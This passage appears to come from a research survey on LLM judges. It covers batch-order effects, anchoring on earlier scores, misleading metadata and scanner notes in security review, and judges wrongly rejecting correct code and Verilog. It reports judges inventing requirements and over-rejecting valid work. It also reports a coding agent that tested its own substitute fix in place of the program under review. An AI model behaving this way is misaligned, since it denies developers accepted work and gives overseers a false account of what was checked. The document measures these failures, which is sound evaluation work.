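Li and Ding tested the statistical model on 100 new batches from each judge. Of the 36 acceptance and rejection rates they compared with its predictions, 34 fell within the model's 95% intervals. This is a good fit, but the test covered only these three judges and one set of proposals. The experiment shows how verdicts within a batch depend on each other, but not whether the judges would have been more accurate with one proposal at a time.

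If the definition of Temkit's score is right, the two experiments found effects in the same direction. In Temkit's experiment, a "yes" was 6 points more likely after a mostly "no" history than after a mostly "yes" one. Both results fit threshold priming better than majority-label bias. However, Temkit found no effect of position within the history, while Li and Ding found that the latest verdicts matter most. Temkit's position test used two small models and mostly balanced turns, so it is weak evidence against Li and Ding's finding.

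People also tend to alternate their decisions. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. Loan officers and baseball umpires showed the same tendency. The economists' preferred explanation is that people expect a random sequence to alternate more than it does, so a long run of approvals feels suspicious. Sequence effects are therefore not unique to LLM judges, but these professions differ too much from code review and moderation to compare the sizes of the effects.

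### Several criteria in one request

Judging several criteria together can also change the verdicts, even for a single item. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two open models check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. Each model checked the criteria in separate requests and then all together.

Batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, showed another threshold shift. It became more permissive, passing more of the criteria that an answer met but also more of those that the answer failed. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

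The increase in "true" verdicts was larger for criteria early and in the middle of the list than for those near the end. Earlier verdicts therefore can't be the main cause, since the first criteria have few or none before them. Judging the whole list at once seems to have made the small judge less careful.

Zhang and colleagues treated the majority verdict of three stronger LLMs as the correct answer, so their accuracy figures measure only agreement with those models.

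Peng and colleagues used human labels and tested stronger judges. Their benchmark has 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. Two groups labelled every pair independently, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Some criteria are easy to misjudge. In one example, an assistant rightly refuses to reveal a secret key but mentions a hidden instruction while refusing. The judge wrongly passes the answer because of the refusal, although the criterion concerns the hidden instruction.

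Six models judged a fifth of the benchmark with different numbers of criteria per request. On research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, putting several criteria in one request changed accuracy slightly, in both directions. On the records of coding agents, all six models lost accuracy once a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The sample has only about 170 coding criteria, so the exact losses are uncertain, but a decline in all six models is unlikely to be a coincidence.

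Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of evidence. To check how an agent used its tools, the judge may have to find every tool call in a record of 49,400 tokens. With five criteria, it has to search the same text five times.

### Fresh contexts or mixed batches

Judging each item in a fresh context removes the history effect, because the prompt contains no other items. Two identical posts then produce identical prompts, regardless of what other users posted earlier. This matters most when each verdict affects a person, as in moderation.

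The extra cost of judging each item in a fresh context is often acceptable. In the example with 50 posts, fresh contexts with a cached rulebook cost 58% more than one large prompt. Lukassen and colleagues paid less than one cent for each verdict made in a separate request.

Judging each item in a fresh context doesn't correct a judge that is already too strict or too lenient, as GPT-4.1 Nano seems to have been on code. Including a few worked examples in every prompt may help. The examples affect the verdicts, as any history would, but they are the same for every item. Some moderation systems instead look up past cases similar to each post, so the context differs from post to post.

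When items must be judged in a batch, Temkit recommends shuffling them and mixing those likely to pass with those likely to fail. Temkit's own data give little support for the mixing. Histories balanced between "yes" and "no" changed verdicts almost as much as histories of mostly "no". In the test with 21 items in one conversation, the average score was −0.116 with good and bad items interleaved and −0.015 with the items sorted. A score of zero means no difference from fresh contexts. The steady drift disappeared when the items were interleaved, but sorting may have caused it. Mixing also requires predicting each verdict fairly well before the judge gives it.

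Shuffling has a sounder justification because it prevents the same item from always following a strong one, although it doesn't protect any single verdict. Li and Ding prove that averaging over enough shuffled batches will identify the best item if the judge follows the simple version of their model and the best item's lead over the second is large enough. They also simulated a more careful arrangement of six items, in which every item appears equally often in each position and after each other item. This raised the chance of picking the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points with a simulated judge based on Claude, but made no measurable difference with one based on Gemini.

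The averages are less reliable for comparing two groups of items, such as the answers of two chatbots. For example, a very weak proposal scoring −2.5 and a strong one scoring 1.5 have acceptance rates of 8% and 82%, which average 45%. Two proposals that both score −0.5 have the same average score but an acceptance rate of only 38%. In a simulation by Li and Ding, two groups had equal average scores but very different spreads. The usual test wrongly reported a difference in 18% of trials with 30 batches and 55% with 150, while a test based on their statistical model stayed close to the intended 5%.

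Judging each item in a fresh context wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from averaging acceptance rates, not from the earlier items in the conversation. The simple average is fine if the question is which group gets more acceptances.

Repeated shuffling also cancels the token savings from batching. In the 50-post example, two shuffled runs would use 32,200 tokens, compared with 26,800 for fresh contexts. A single run uses fewer tokens, but earlier items and the strictness of that batch can affect each verdict. Batches therefore make most sense when the shared instructions are very long, or when the aim is to rank items against each other.

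A team can measure the excess in its own system by judging a sample of items twice in fresh contexts and once in a batch. Counting changes to "yes" and to "no" separately shows whether the batch makes the judge more lenient or stricter, which the flip rate alone doesn't show. Temkit also suggests watching the share of accepted items during a session, but that share changes with the quality of the incoming items.

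Temkit also suggests using fresh contexts only for uncertain items, which saves money if the judge returns a usable probability. However, the uncertainty has to come from a request without history, since the batch may already have changed it. For long coding records, Peng and colleagues' results favour one criterion per request. The requests can share a cached copy of the record if each prompt puts the record first and the criterion last.

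## Earlier scores, author names and task wording shown with the item

A judge that sees one item in a fresh context can still get a lot of information about it from the rest of the prompt. According to Qodo's *Local and global metadata injection with multi-stage analysis*, the company's commercial code reviewer, Qodo Merge, retrieves a pull request's title, branch name, author's description and commit messages (developers' notes on each saved change), along with the changed lines and the full text of every modified file. CodeRabbit, a rival product, also includes reports from scanners, programs that search code for known kinds of flaw, according to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

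Some systems have a model revise its answer until a judge passes it, and may send the judge the previous score with each new draft. In moderation, an LLM judge may see each message along with a label from a cheap classifier. The person writing the prompt can ask the judge to confirm that code is safe or to find what is wrong with it.

People can also plant such cues on purpose to steer a verdict.

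### A low score from an earlier round

Anchoring is the effect of an earlier score or verdict on a later judgment of the same item. The name comes from an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

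Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for the same effect in eight models. They used 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judge scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
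- The prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The prompt added the number of the attempt and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99.

The earlier score was therefore always a fail and had nothing to do with the text. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
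|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For the first seven judges, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero, though only just for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. None of these judges dates from late 2026, so the changes may differ in size for current models.

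The average score fell least for code review, by 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 in the other three categories. The test included only five code reviews, and models differed widely on them, so this is weak evidence that anchoring doesn't affect judgments of code.

It is also unclear how much the earlier score itself matters. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without any metadata, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. The prompts with an earlier score also gave the attempt number, so the score may not explain the whole drop. An earlier 3.9 lowered the result about as much as an earlier 1.0, which suggests that only the earlier failure mattered, not the size of the score. On one of the summaries, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. The experiment didn't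 include any earlier passing scores, which might have raised the new scores.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. People had labelled each one compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's original classifier, a small Llama model, was right on only half of them.

GPT-4.1 judged the messages again. Of the 222 that the classifier had got wrong, it corrected 48 when it saw no earlier label, but only 25 when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, which is 48% fewer. For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had got right, the researchers presented one of the two wrong labels as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label. When shown the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 (10.18%).

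A few of those 17 might have changed by chance, which the study didn't check with a plain repeat. But across all 219 messages, the number of verdicts that matched the assigned wrong label rose from 25 to 41, and random variation wouldn't be expected to favour that label.

The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. One told the judge to analyse each criterion step by step before deciding. The other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. Combining the two groups of messages gives these totals:

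| Instruction | Correct without a label (of 441) | Correct with a wrong label (of 441) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 215 | 175 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 231 | 187 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 |

The warning reduced the loss from 40 messages to 16. It eliminated the average loss on the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, although 7 of 163 correct verdicts still switched to the wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge a little overall, but the judge still lost 44 correct verdicts when shown the label.

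Neither the warning nor the instruction to reason step by step kept an earlier score from lowering GPT-4.1's scores. For the summary mentioned above, its average fell by 0.43 points with no added instruction, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, the drop no longer depended on the size of the earlier score, so a team that compared only low and high earlier scores would wrongly conclude that the warning had fixed the problem. This comparison used one model and one text. A warning may be worth trying, but it needs to be tested on the task at hand, and leaving out an irrelevant score is simpler.

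### The same code with different notes

Shahriar and colleagues tested earlier verdicts, authors' standing and task wording on the same code. Eight models had to say whether a program contained a security flaw. The main test set has 435 faulty functions in C or C++ and a repaired version of each, and two further sets contain only faulty Java and Python code. Each kind of cue came in a reassuring and an alarming version:

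| Cue | Reassuring | Alarming | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task wording | Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing a flaw can lead to a breach | 33.2% |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code "SAFE" | It marked the code "VULNERABLE" | 23.5% |
| Author | A principal security engineer | A newly hired junior developer | 18.4% |

The averages also include a second pair of prompts for each cue. One pair asked the judge either to verify that the code follows security guidelines or to identify violations. Another described the code as having passed or not passed earlier checks, and the third credited it to a long-standing or a first-time contributor.

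Susceptibility compares the judge's recall, the share of faulty programs it flags, under the two versions:

$$S = \frac{|R_{\text{alarming}} - R_{\text{reassuring}}|}{R_{\text{neutral}}}$$

Llama 3.3 flagged 69.2% of the faulty C and C++ functions when the prompt said an analysis had marked them vulnerable, 28.3% when it said they had been marked safe, and 52.2% with no note. Susceptibility is the difference between the first two figures divided by the third, which gives 40.9 / 52.2, or 78%. DeepSeek V3.1 also comes to 78%, although its difference was only 25.4 points, because it flagged just 32.6% of the faulty functions with no note. The same difference therefore gives a higher susceptibility for a model that flags fewer faulty functions without a note.

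It also doesn't show the direction of the change, and some models moved the opposite way from what the added information suggested. GPT 5.2 flagged 81% of the faulty functions when told that an analysis had found them vulnerable, but 90% when told they were safe. It also flagged slightly more code attributed to the principal engineer than to the junior developer. Mistral Small 3 showed the same reversal when given an explicit earlier verdict, flagging 76% when told the code was vulnerable and 85% when told it was safe. It responded as expected to the milder note that the code had or hadn't passed its checks. Shahriar and colleagues can't explain these reversals.

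Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged more of the principal engineer's code than the other author's in Java and Python, but the gap in C and C++ was under one point. That small gap is misleading because naming either author raised the model's recall from 73% to about 83%. Comparing two cues can't reveal an effect they share, so such a test also needs a neutral prompt.

All eight models responded in the expected direction to task wording, but it is debatable whether all of that is bias. One sentence mentioned delays from false alarms and another mentioned breaches from missed flaws, and a judge might reasonably treat either as an instruction about which mistake to avoid. The sentence about delays lowered recall by an average of 25 points from the neutral prompt, while the sentence about breaches barely changed it. Anyone who adds a remark about wasted developer time to a security prompt may therefore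 lose far more detections than intended.

### Threshold shift

The extra detections in this study do not show that the judge became better at finding flaws, because false alarms rose with them. Across 48 combinations of model and prompt pair, each extra percentage point of recall came with 0.99 points more false alarms on the repaired functions.

Here is what that means for 100 faulty and 100 sound programs, using Llama 3.3's measured rates, rounded:

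| Note about the code | Faulty programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Correct verdicts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "SAFE" | 28 | 23 | 105 |
| None | 52 | 49 | 103 |
| Marked "VULNERABLE" | 69 | 68 | 101 |

With the last note instead of the first, the judge catches 41 more faulty programs but wrongly rejects 45 more sound ones, so its total of correct verdicts falls by only four. This is a shift in the judge's threshold for rejecting programs. Comments in the code had the same effect in tests by Moon and colleagues.

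One way to picture it is to suppose that the judge gives each program a suspicion score $s$ and flags the program if $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$. An alarming note adds the same amount $c$ to every score, so the judge now flags every program with

$$s > t - c$$

This flags both the faulty and the sound programs that were just below the threshold. If the note had instead helped the judge read the code, only the faulty programs' scores would have risen. The judge would then have flagged 69 faulty programs and still only 49 sound ones, making it right on 120 of 200.

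A threshold shift does more harm when faults are rare. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty, replacing the "SAFE" note with the "VULNERABLE" note leads the model to detect about 4 more faults and raise about 40 more false alarms.

The judges' explanations also suggest they hadn't found the flaws. GPT 5.2 flagged nine faulty functions only when the prompt credited them to the principal engineer. It named the real flaw in two, named part of it in two more, and described a nonexistent problem in the other five.

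Detections and false alarms also match closely because these judges could barely tell the faulty functions from the repaired ones even without a note (52 and 49 for Llama 3.3). The two versions often differ by a single added check. When a judge can't separate two groups, anything that makes it flag more of one will also make it flag more of the other. On faults that are easier to see, a lower threshold could add false alarms without many new detections, because the judge would already have caught most of the faults.

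### Authors and wording in other tasks

People also judge code by its author. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. They rated the same code lower in quality, readability and security when its author was labelled "Level 1" than when the author was labelled "Principal". They left about as many comments either way, and a label saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference.

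Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues found in *Justice in Judgment* (2025) that LLM reviewers of scientific papers favour authors from highly ranked institutions. Seniority and publication record also mattered, enough to decide some borderline papers, while gender had a smaller effect. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that LLM reviewers approved 70.6% of women's code submissions and 62.9% of men's, although the two groups' code did about equally well on tests. The women and men had written different programs, so this comparison is less conclusive than one that changes only the name on the same text.

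In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models to assess 4,800 statements on social and political topics. The models agreed closely when the prompt gave no source, but their agreement broke down when it attributed a statement to another LLM or to a person of a particular nationality. Including a user's profile in a prompt for moderating posts could have a similar effect.

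A stricter test of wording asks the same question in opposite forms. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether a comment was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. A judge that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself. On 1,000 comments, GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.4%. Larger models weren't always more consistent, as Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% and the 7B version on 6%. GPT-5's rate was higher, at 10.7%, when it judged whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal. The study didn't subtract changes that happen by chance, so the effect of wording on the strongest judges may be even smaller than their rates here.

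Task wording can give a judge a reason to be lenient without changing the question it is asked. In 18,240 judgments by three models, *Context Over Content* found more lenient verdicts when the prompt said that low scores would have consequences for the model under evaluation, although those consequences have no bearing on whether its answer was safe or correct.

### Claims that the judge can check

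A note such as "An analysis marked this code safe" gives the judge nothing specific to check. A scanner can also report that the program checks an index on line 12 before using it, which the judge can verify by reading that line. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested specific notes like this on faulty C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. They compared true notes with two kinds of false notes about the same operations. False assurances said a missing check was present, and false alarms said an existing check was missing.

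False assurances lowered the detection of faulty functions by 11 to 19 points for five of the eleven model configurations; the other six showed no statistically significant drop. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms, which prompted it to look for the check and find it. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, which it tended to repeat as fact before moving on.

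A simple threshold shift can't explain this, because it would make the judge follow both kinds of false note about equally. So the explanation from the previous experiment fits vague cues better than specific ones.

False assurances are also somewhat harder to refute, because the judge has to establish that a check is missing. This difficulty seems to be the smaller part of the problem. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat verify every claim in a separate request, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could usually spot a false assurance, but it often didn't verify the claim during an ordinary review.

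One remedy is to check each assurance against the code in a separate first request, then show the judge which ones the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the assurances were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could be chance. Adding instructions to the review prompt was less reliable. The best instruction, which described the assurances as claims still to be verified, raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions but by only 7 on a second set, where the gain was no longer significant.

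### When accompanying information is evidence

A cue is evidence if it is more common with bad items than with good ones. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{faulty})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{sound})}$$

If a scanner flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones, its flag multiplies the odds of a fault by four. A score drawn at random leaves the odds unchanged, so the judge should ignore it. But Kapetanovic and colleagues never told the judges that the scores were random, and a real earlier score would usually carry some information. Their test on marketing messages likewise showed the judge only wrong labels, so it measures the harm from wrong labels but not any benefit from correct ones.

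Shahriar and colleagues argue that models misuse the cues, because looking more closely at sound code wouldn't produce more false alarms. However, a judge that is unsure about a program should be readier to flag it after a credible warning, and it will then flag some sound programs too. Whether this makes the judge more accurate depends on how reliable the cue is. Suppose the imaginary scanner above supplies the "SAFE" and "VULNERABLE" notes for the 200 programs, and Llama 3.3 responds to each note at the rates in the table. It would flag 61 faulty programs and 32 sound ones, and be right on 129 of 200 instead of 103. The threshold shifts as much as before, but now the shift mostly applies to the right programs. The scanner alone would still be more accurate than the judge, since it would be right on 160.

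Showing a judge an earlier verdict can be a problem even when that verdict is accurate. If a team uses a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes, a second judge that relies on the first verdict defeats that purpose.

Seniority is a harder case. Butler and colleagues cite a study of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had 62% lower odds of meeting heavy pushback than junior ones. They estimate very roughly that a third of that difference could come from reviewers treating identical code differently depending on the author's seniority. The rest may reflect real differences in the code or the tasks. But a reviewer who has the code can look for those differences directly, so the author's rank helps only with what the code doesn't reveal.

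Moderation should be fair as well as accurate. Two people who post the same insult should get the same verdict under a rule against insults, even if one belongs to a group that breaks the rule more often. But the judge needs to see a user's earlier posts to apply a rule against posting the same advertisement repeatedly.

### What removing it costs

The simplest protection is to leave the cue out, which has almost no downside for some cues. A random or outdated score contains no information about the text, and Shahriar and colleagues consider author names and branch names easy to drop.

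Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, found that eight models often gained more from the descriptions of the issue and the pull request than from the surrounding code. One of their examples is a change to how a web framework handles sets. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines might comment on style, but the description explains which bug the change is meant to fix, and so what the reviewer should check.

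Scanner notes can also be worth keeping. When Liu and Gao deleted all assurances from the true notes, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by 10 points. Deleting them from the false notes did not improve the rate.

Adding context to a prompt can make models perform worse. In Kumar's *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 350 pull requests, all eight models did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the changes and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that also included details such as test signatures and how the code runs. A team may therefore be able to shorten its prompts without losing quality if it keeps the parts that explain the change.

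Shahriar and colleagues suggest using one request to judge the code's security without the description or commit messages, and another that uses that text to check whether the code does what its author intended. They haven't tested how well this works. It would need a second request for every change, as does Liu and Gao's method of checking a scanner's claims first.

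## Errors in code review

Comments, variable names and notes can shift an LLM judge's verdict on code, but these judges also make mistakes when nothing in the prompt is misleading. "Code review" can refer to several tasks, and the number of mistakes depends on the task.

The narrowest task is deciding whether a program meets a written requirement. The answer is yes or no, and tests can usually check it. Finding the defects in a change to a large program is more open, because the change may contain any kind of fault, or none. Commenting on a pull request is broader still, because a comment may concern naming, structure or documentation as well as defects, and its value depends partly on what the developer was trying to do. Picking the better of two programs, as in CodeJudgeBench, is a different task, because one of them is known to be right.

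### Correct programs that judges reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied the yes-or-no task. They used over 700 pairs of short Python programs from three benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs. Each pair had a requirement in plain English, a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged every program separately, without running it: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller open models. There were three prompts:

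- The judge gives only a verdict.
- The judge gives a verdict, then a short explanation.
- The judge gives a verdict and, if it is "no", explains the fault and writes a corrected program.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that also asked the judge to explain and fix the code. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, false rejection rose from 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt to 60.7% with the longer one, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The longer prompt mostly shifted the judges' threshold toward rejecting code.

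GPT-4o changed the most, rejecting 26% of the correct HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and 73% with the longest. Gemini's rejection rate rose from 26% to 34%.

Jin and Chen also sorted the judges' explanations for 4,190 false rejections. About 48% called the algorithm wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% claimed a boundary error (such as stopping one item too early), and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

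### Testing the proposed fix

A judge that writes a fix provides something that software can run. Jin and Chen used this to build a fix-guided filter. When the judge rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, because the fix changed nothing |
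| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice |

With the longest prompt, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose by up to 2.5 percentage points in most settings, because some faulty programs pass weak tests.

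The filter requires tests, which limits its use. A team with good tests can run them on the original program and may not need the judge's verdict. The comparison on generated inputs is more useful to a team with few tests, since it can show that a fix changes nothing even when nobody has written down the right outputs.

### When the "correct" program is wrong

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with the same programs and prompts but six newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 and Qwen 3.8. Farrag added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks and checked whether the benchmark's labels were correct.

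The MBPP tests in the original study's code defined assertions to compare each program's output with the expected output, but never called them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag called the assertions, 507 of the 533 supposedly correct programs passed and none of the faulty ones did.

Those 533 pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so a single mislabelled program could count against a judge several times. Of the 528 distinct faulty programs, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told judges to ignore. With the indentation repaired, 28 of them matched a program that passed its tests and had no known defect. If a judge followed the instructions and accepted one of these, its answer was scored as a false acceptance.

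Farrag ran the programs against stronger tests and dropped those whose results contradicted their labels. That left an audited set of 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled faulty. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the "correct" programs, concentrating on those a judge had rejected, and found real defects in 79 of the 424.

One task, for example, asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 the answer is 7, but the benchmark's program returns 6. Some defects were harder to see, such as failures in Java programs when a number grows too large for its type. A judge had already identified 29 of the 39 newly confirmed defects in one group, but the benchmark had counted those objections as errors.

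Farrag calls the labels after this second check adjudicated. The false rejection rates at each stage were:

| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, five older models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

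False acceptance on the adjudicated labels was 1.0% with the verdict-only prompt and 0.8% with the longest one.

### How much newer models and better labels explain

With the longest prompt, false rejection fell by 54.8 points from the top of the table to the bottom. About 40 points of that drop occurred between the first and second rows, where newer models judged the same programs under the same scoring, so better labels can't explain it. The newer models probably explain most of this part, but the temperature setting, the system prompt and how the models were accessed also changed, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

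Correcting the labels accounts for most of the other 14 points. Java programs and a stricter method of reading verdicts, both added at the audited stage, may account for a small part.

Faulty labels probably inflated the original 60.7% as well, though they can't account for most of it. A judge that rejected only the 79 defective programs in the audited set would have had an apparent false rejection rate of 19%.

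The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low because Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, so some defective programs that every judge accepted may still count as correct. The rates also depend on how strictly one reads a requirement, and rise to 5.0% and 8.7% if programs that fail only at the limits of their number type count as correct.

Error rates also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the audited labels with the longest prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5% of the programs labelled correct and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 4%, compared with 19% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

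Asking for an explanation and a fix still raised the false rejection rate for all six judges. The increase was 5.4 points on the audited labels, compared with 18.8 in the original study. The relative increases were much closer, since in both studies the longest prompt led to roughly one and a half times as many false rejections as the shortest.

### One hundred submissions

Suppose developers submit 100 programs and 10 are faulty. At the adjudicated rates, a verdict-only judge catches 9.9 of the 10 faulty programs and rejects 3.7% of the 90 correct ones, or 3.3. The share of its flags that are right is

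$$\frac{10 \times 0.990}{10 \times 0.990 + 90 \times 0.037} = \frac{9.9}{13.2} \approx 75\%$$

When the judge must also explain and fix, it still catches 9.9 faulty programs but wrongly rejects 5.3 correct ones, so about 65% of the programs it rejects (9.9 / 15.2) are faulty. Developers get two more false alarms but also get an explanation and a proposed repair for each rejected program.

Both shares of correct flags depend heavily on how common faults are. With 30 faulty programs in 100, they rise to 92% and 88%, and with only one, they fall to 21% and 15%. They also depend on the labels used. On the audited labels, with 10 faulty programs in 100, only about 51% and 41% of the flags would be right.

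### What the fixes and test results added

When judges correctly rejected a program, their fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews, or 85.1% on the benchmarks with the most thorough tests. In the example above, that is about 9.2 working fixes.

Farrag used two LLMs to check the explanations for correct rejections, and by their assessment 99.5% identified the planted fault. Jin and Chen had reported lower figures, 38% to 75%, but they measured whether the explanation matched the benchmark's category for the fault, such as "missing logic" or "value misuse". Developers usually don't need the category if they know which line is wrong.

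Fixing a correct program is riskier. For audited programs labelled correct, 17.5% of the judges' proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run. Excluding programs that later proved defective raises the failure rate to 29% (35 of 121). Developers should therefore check that a reported fault exists, then test the proposed fix before applying it.

Farrag also reran the fix-guided filter on the Python programs. The filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct, which lowered the rejection rate for those programs from 12.5% to 8.6%. The reduction was smaller than in the original study, partly because many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 64 cases the program and the fix gave different outputs for an input that the requirement allows, and the requirement supported the fix in 57 of them. Among programs with no established defect, the filter reversed 30 of 58 rejections.

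Showing the judge test results reduced false rejections only slightly. Farrag ran each program on the examples printed in its requirement and added the outputs to the judge's prompt. The false rejection rate fell by 1.5 points on the audited labels and by 0.4 on the adjudicated ones, a difference that could be chance. One likely reason is that the judges' objections often concern inputs that the examples don't cover.

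A model that can run code may still not test the program it is reviewing. In a small extra experiment, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed the audited HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. The agent issued commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Such a run can show that the fix works, but not whether the original program fails.

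### Hardware modules

LLM judges also reject too many hardware designs. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. One module in each pair passes its simulation tests and the other fails. Most of the faulty modules contain real mistakes made by LLMs that write code.

The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while 11 of the 12 accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty ones:

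| Judge | Correct modules rejected | Faulty modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |

Some of the reasons resemble those in Jin and Chen's study. Judges invented requirements about timing or circuit resets, misapplied the rules of Verilog, and rejected legal constructs from a newer version of the language.

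Some labels were wrong here too. Mahmud found six pairs in which the "faulty" module behaved the same as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These pairs accounted for half of the apparent missed faults before they were removed.

Mahmud's standard prompt told the judge to give its verdict before its reason. In 15 responses, the reason supported the opposite verdict. For instance, Gemma 4 called a module correct, then explained that the module computed XOR although the specification required XNOR.

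Asking for the reason before the verdict and telling the judge to trace the logic step by step raised the accuracy of three weaker judges by 11 to 16 points, mainly by reducing false rejections. Changing only the order raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding only the instruction, with the verdict still first, did not improve accuracy. The order may help explain why the judges in Jin and Chen's study were no more accurate when they gave explanations, since those prompts also put the verdict first and the explanation came too late to correct it.

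Asking the same judge repeatedly didn't help, because the models made the same mistakes each time. Mahmud drew five answers per module from three models and took a majority vote, but 93% to 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts.

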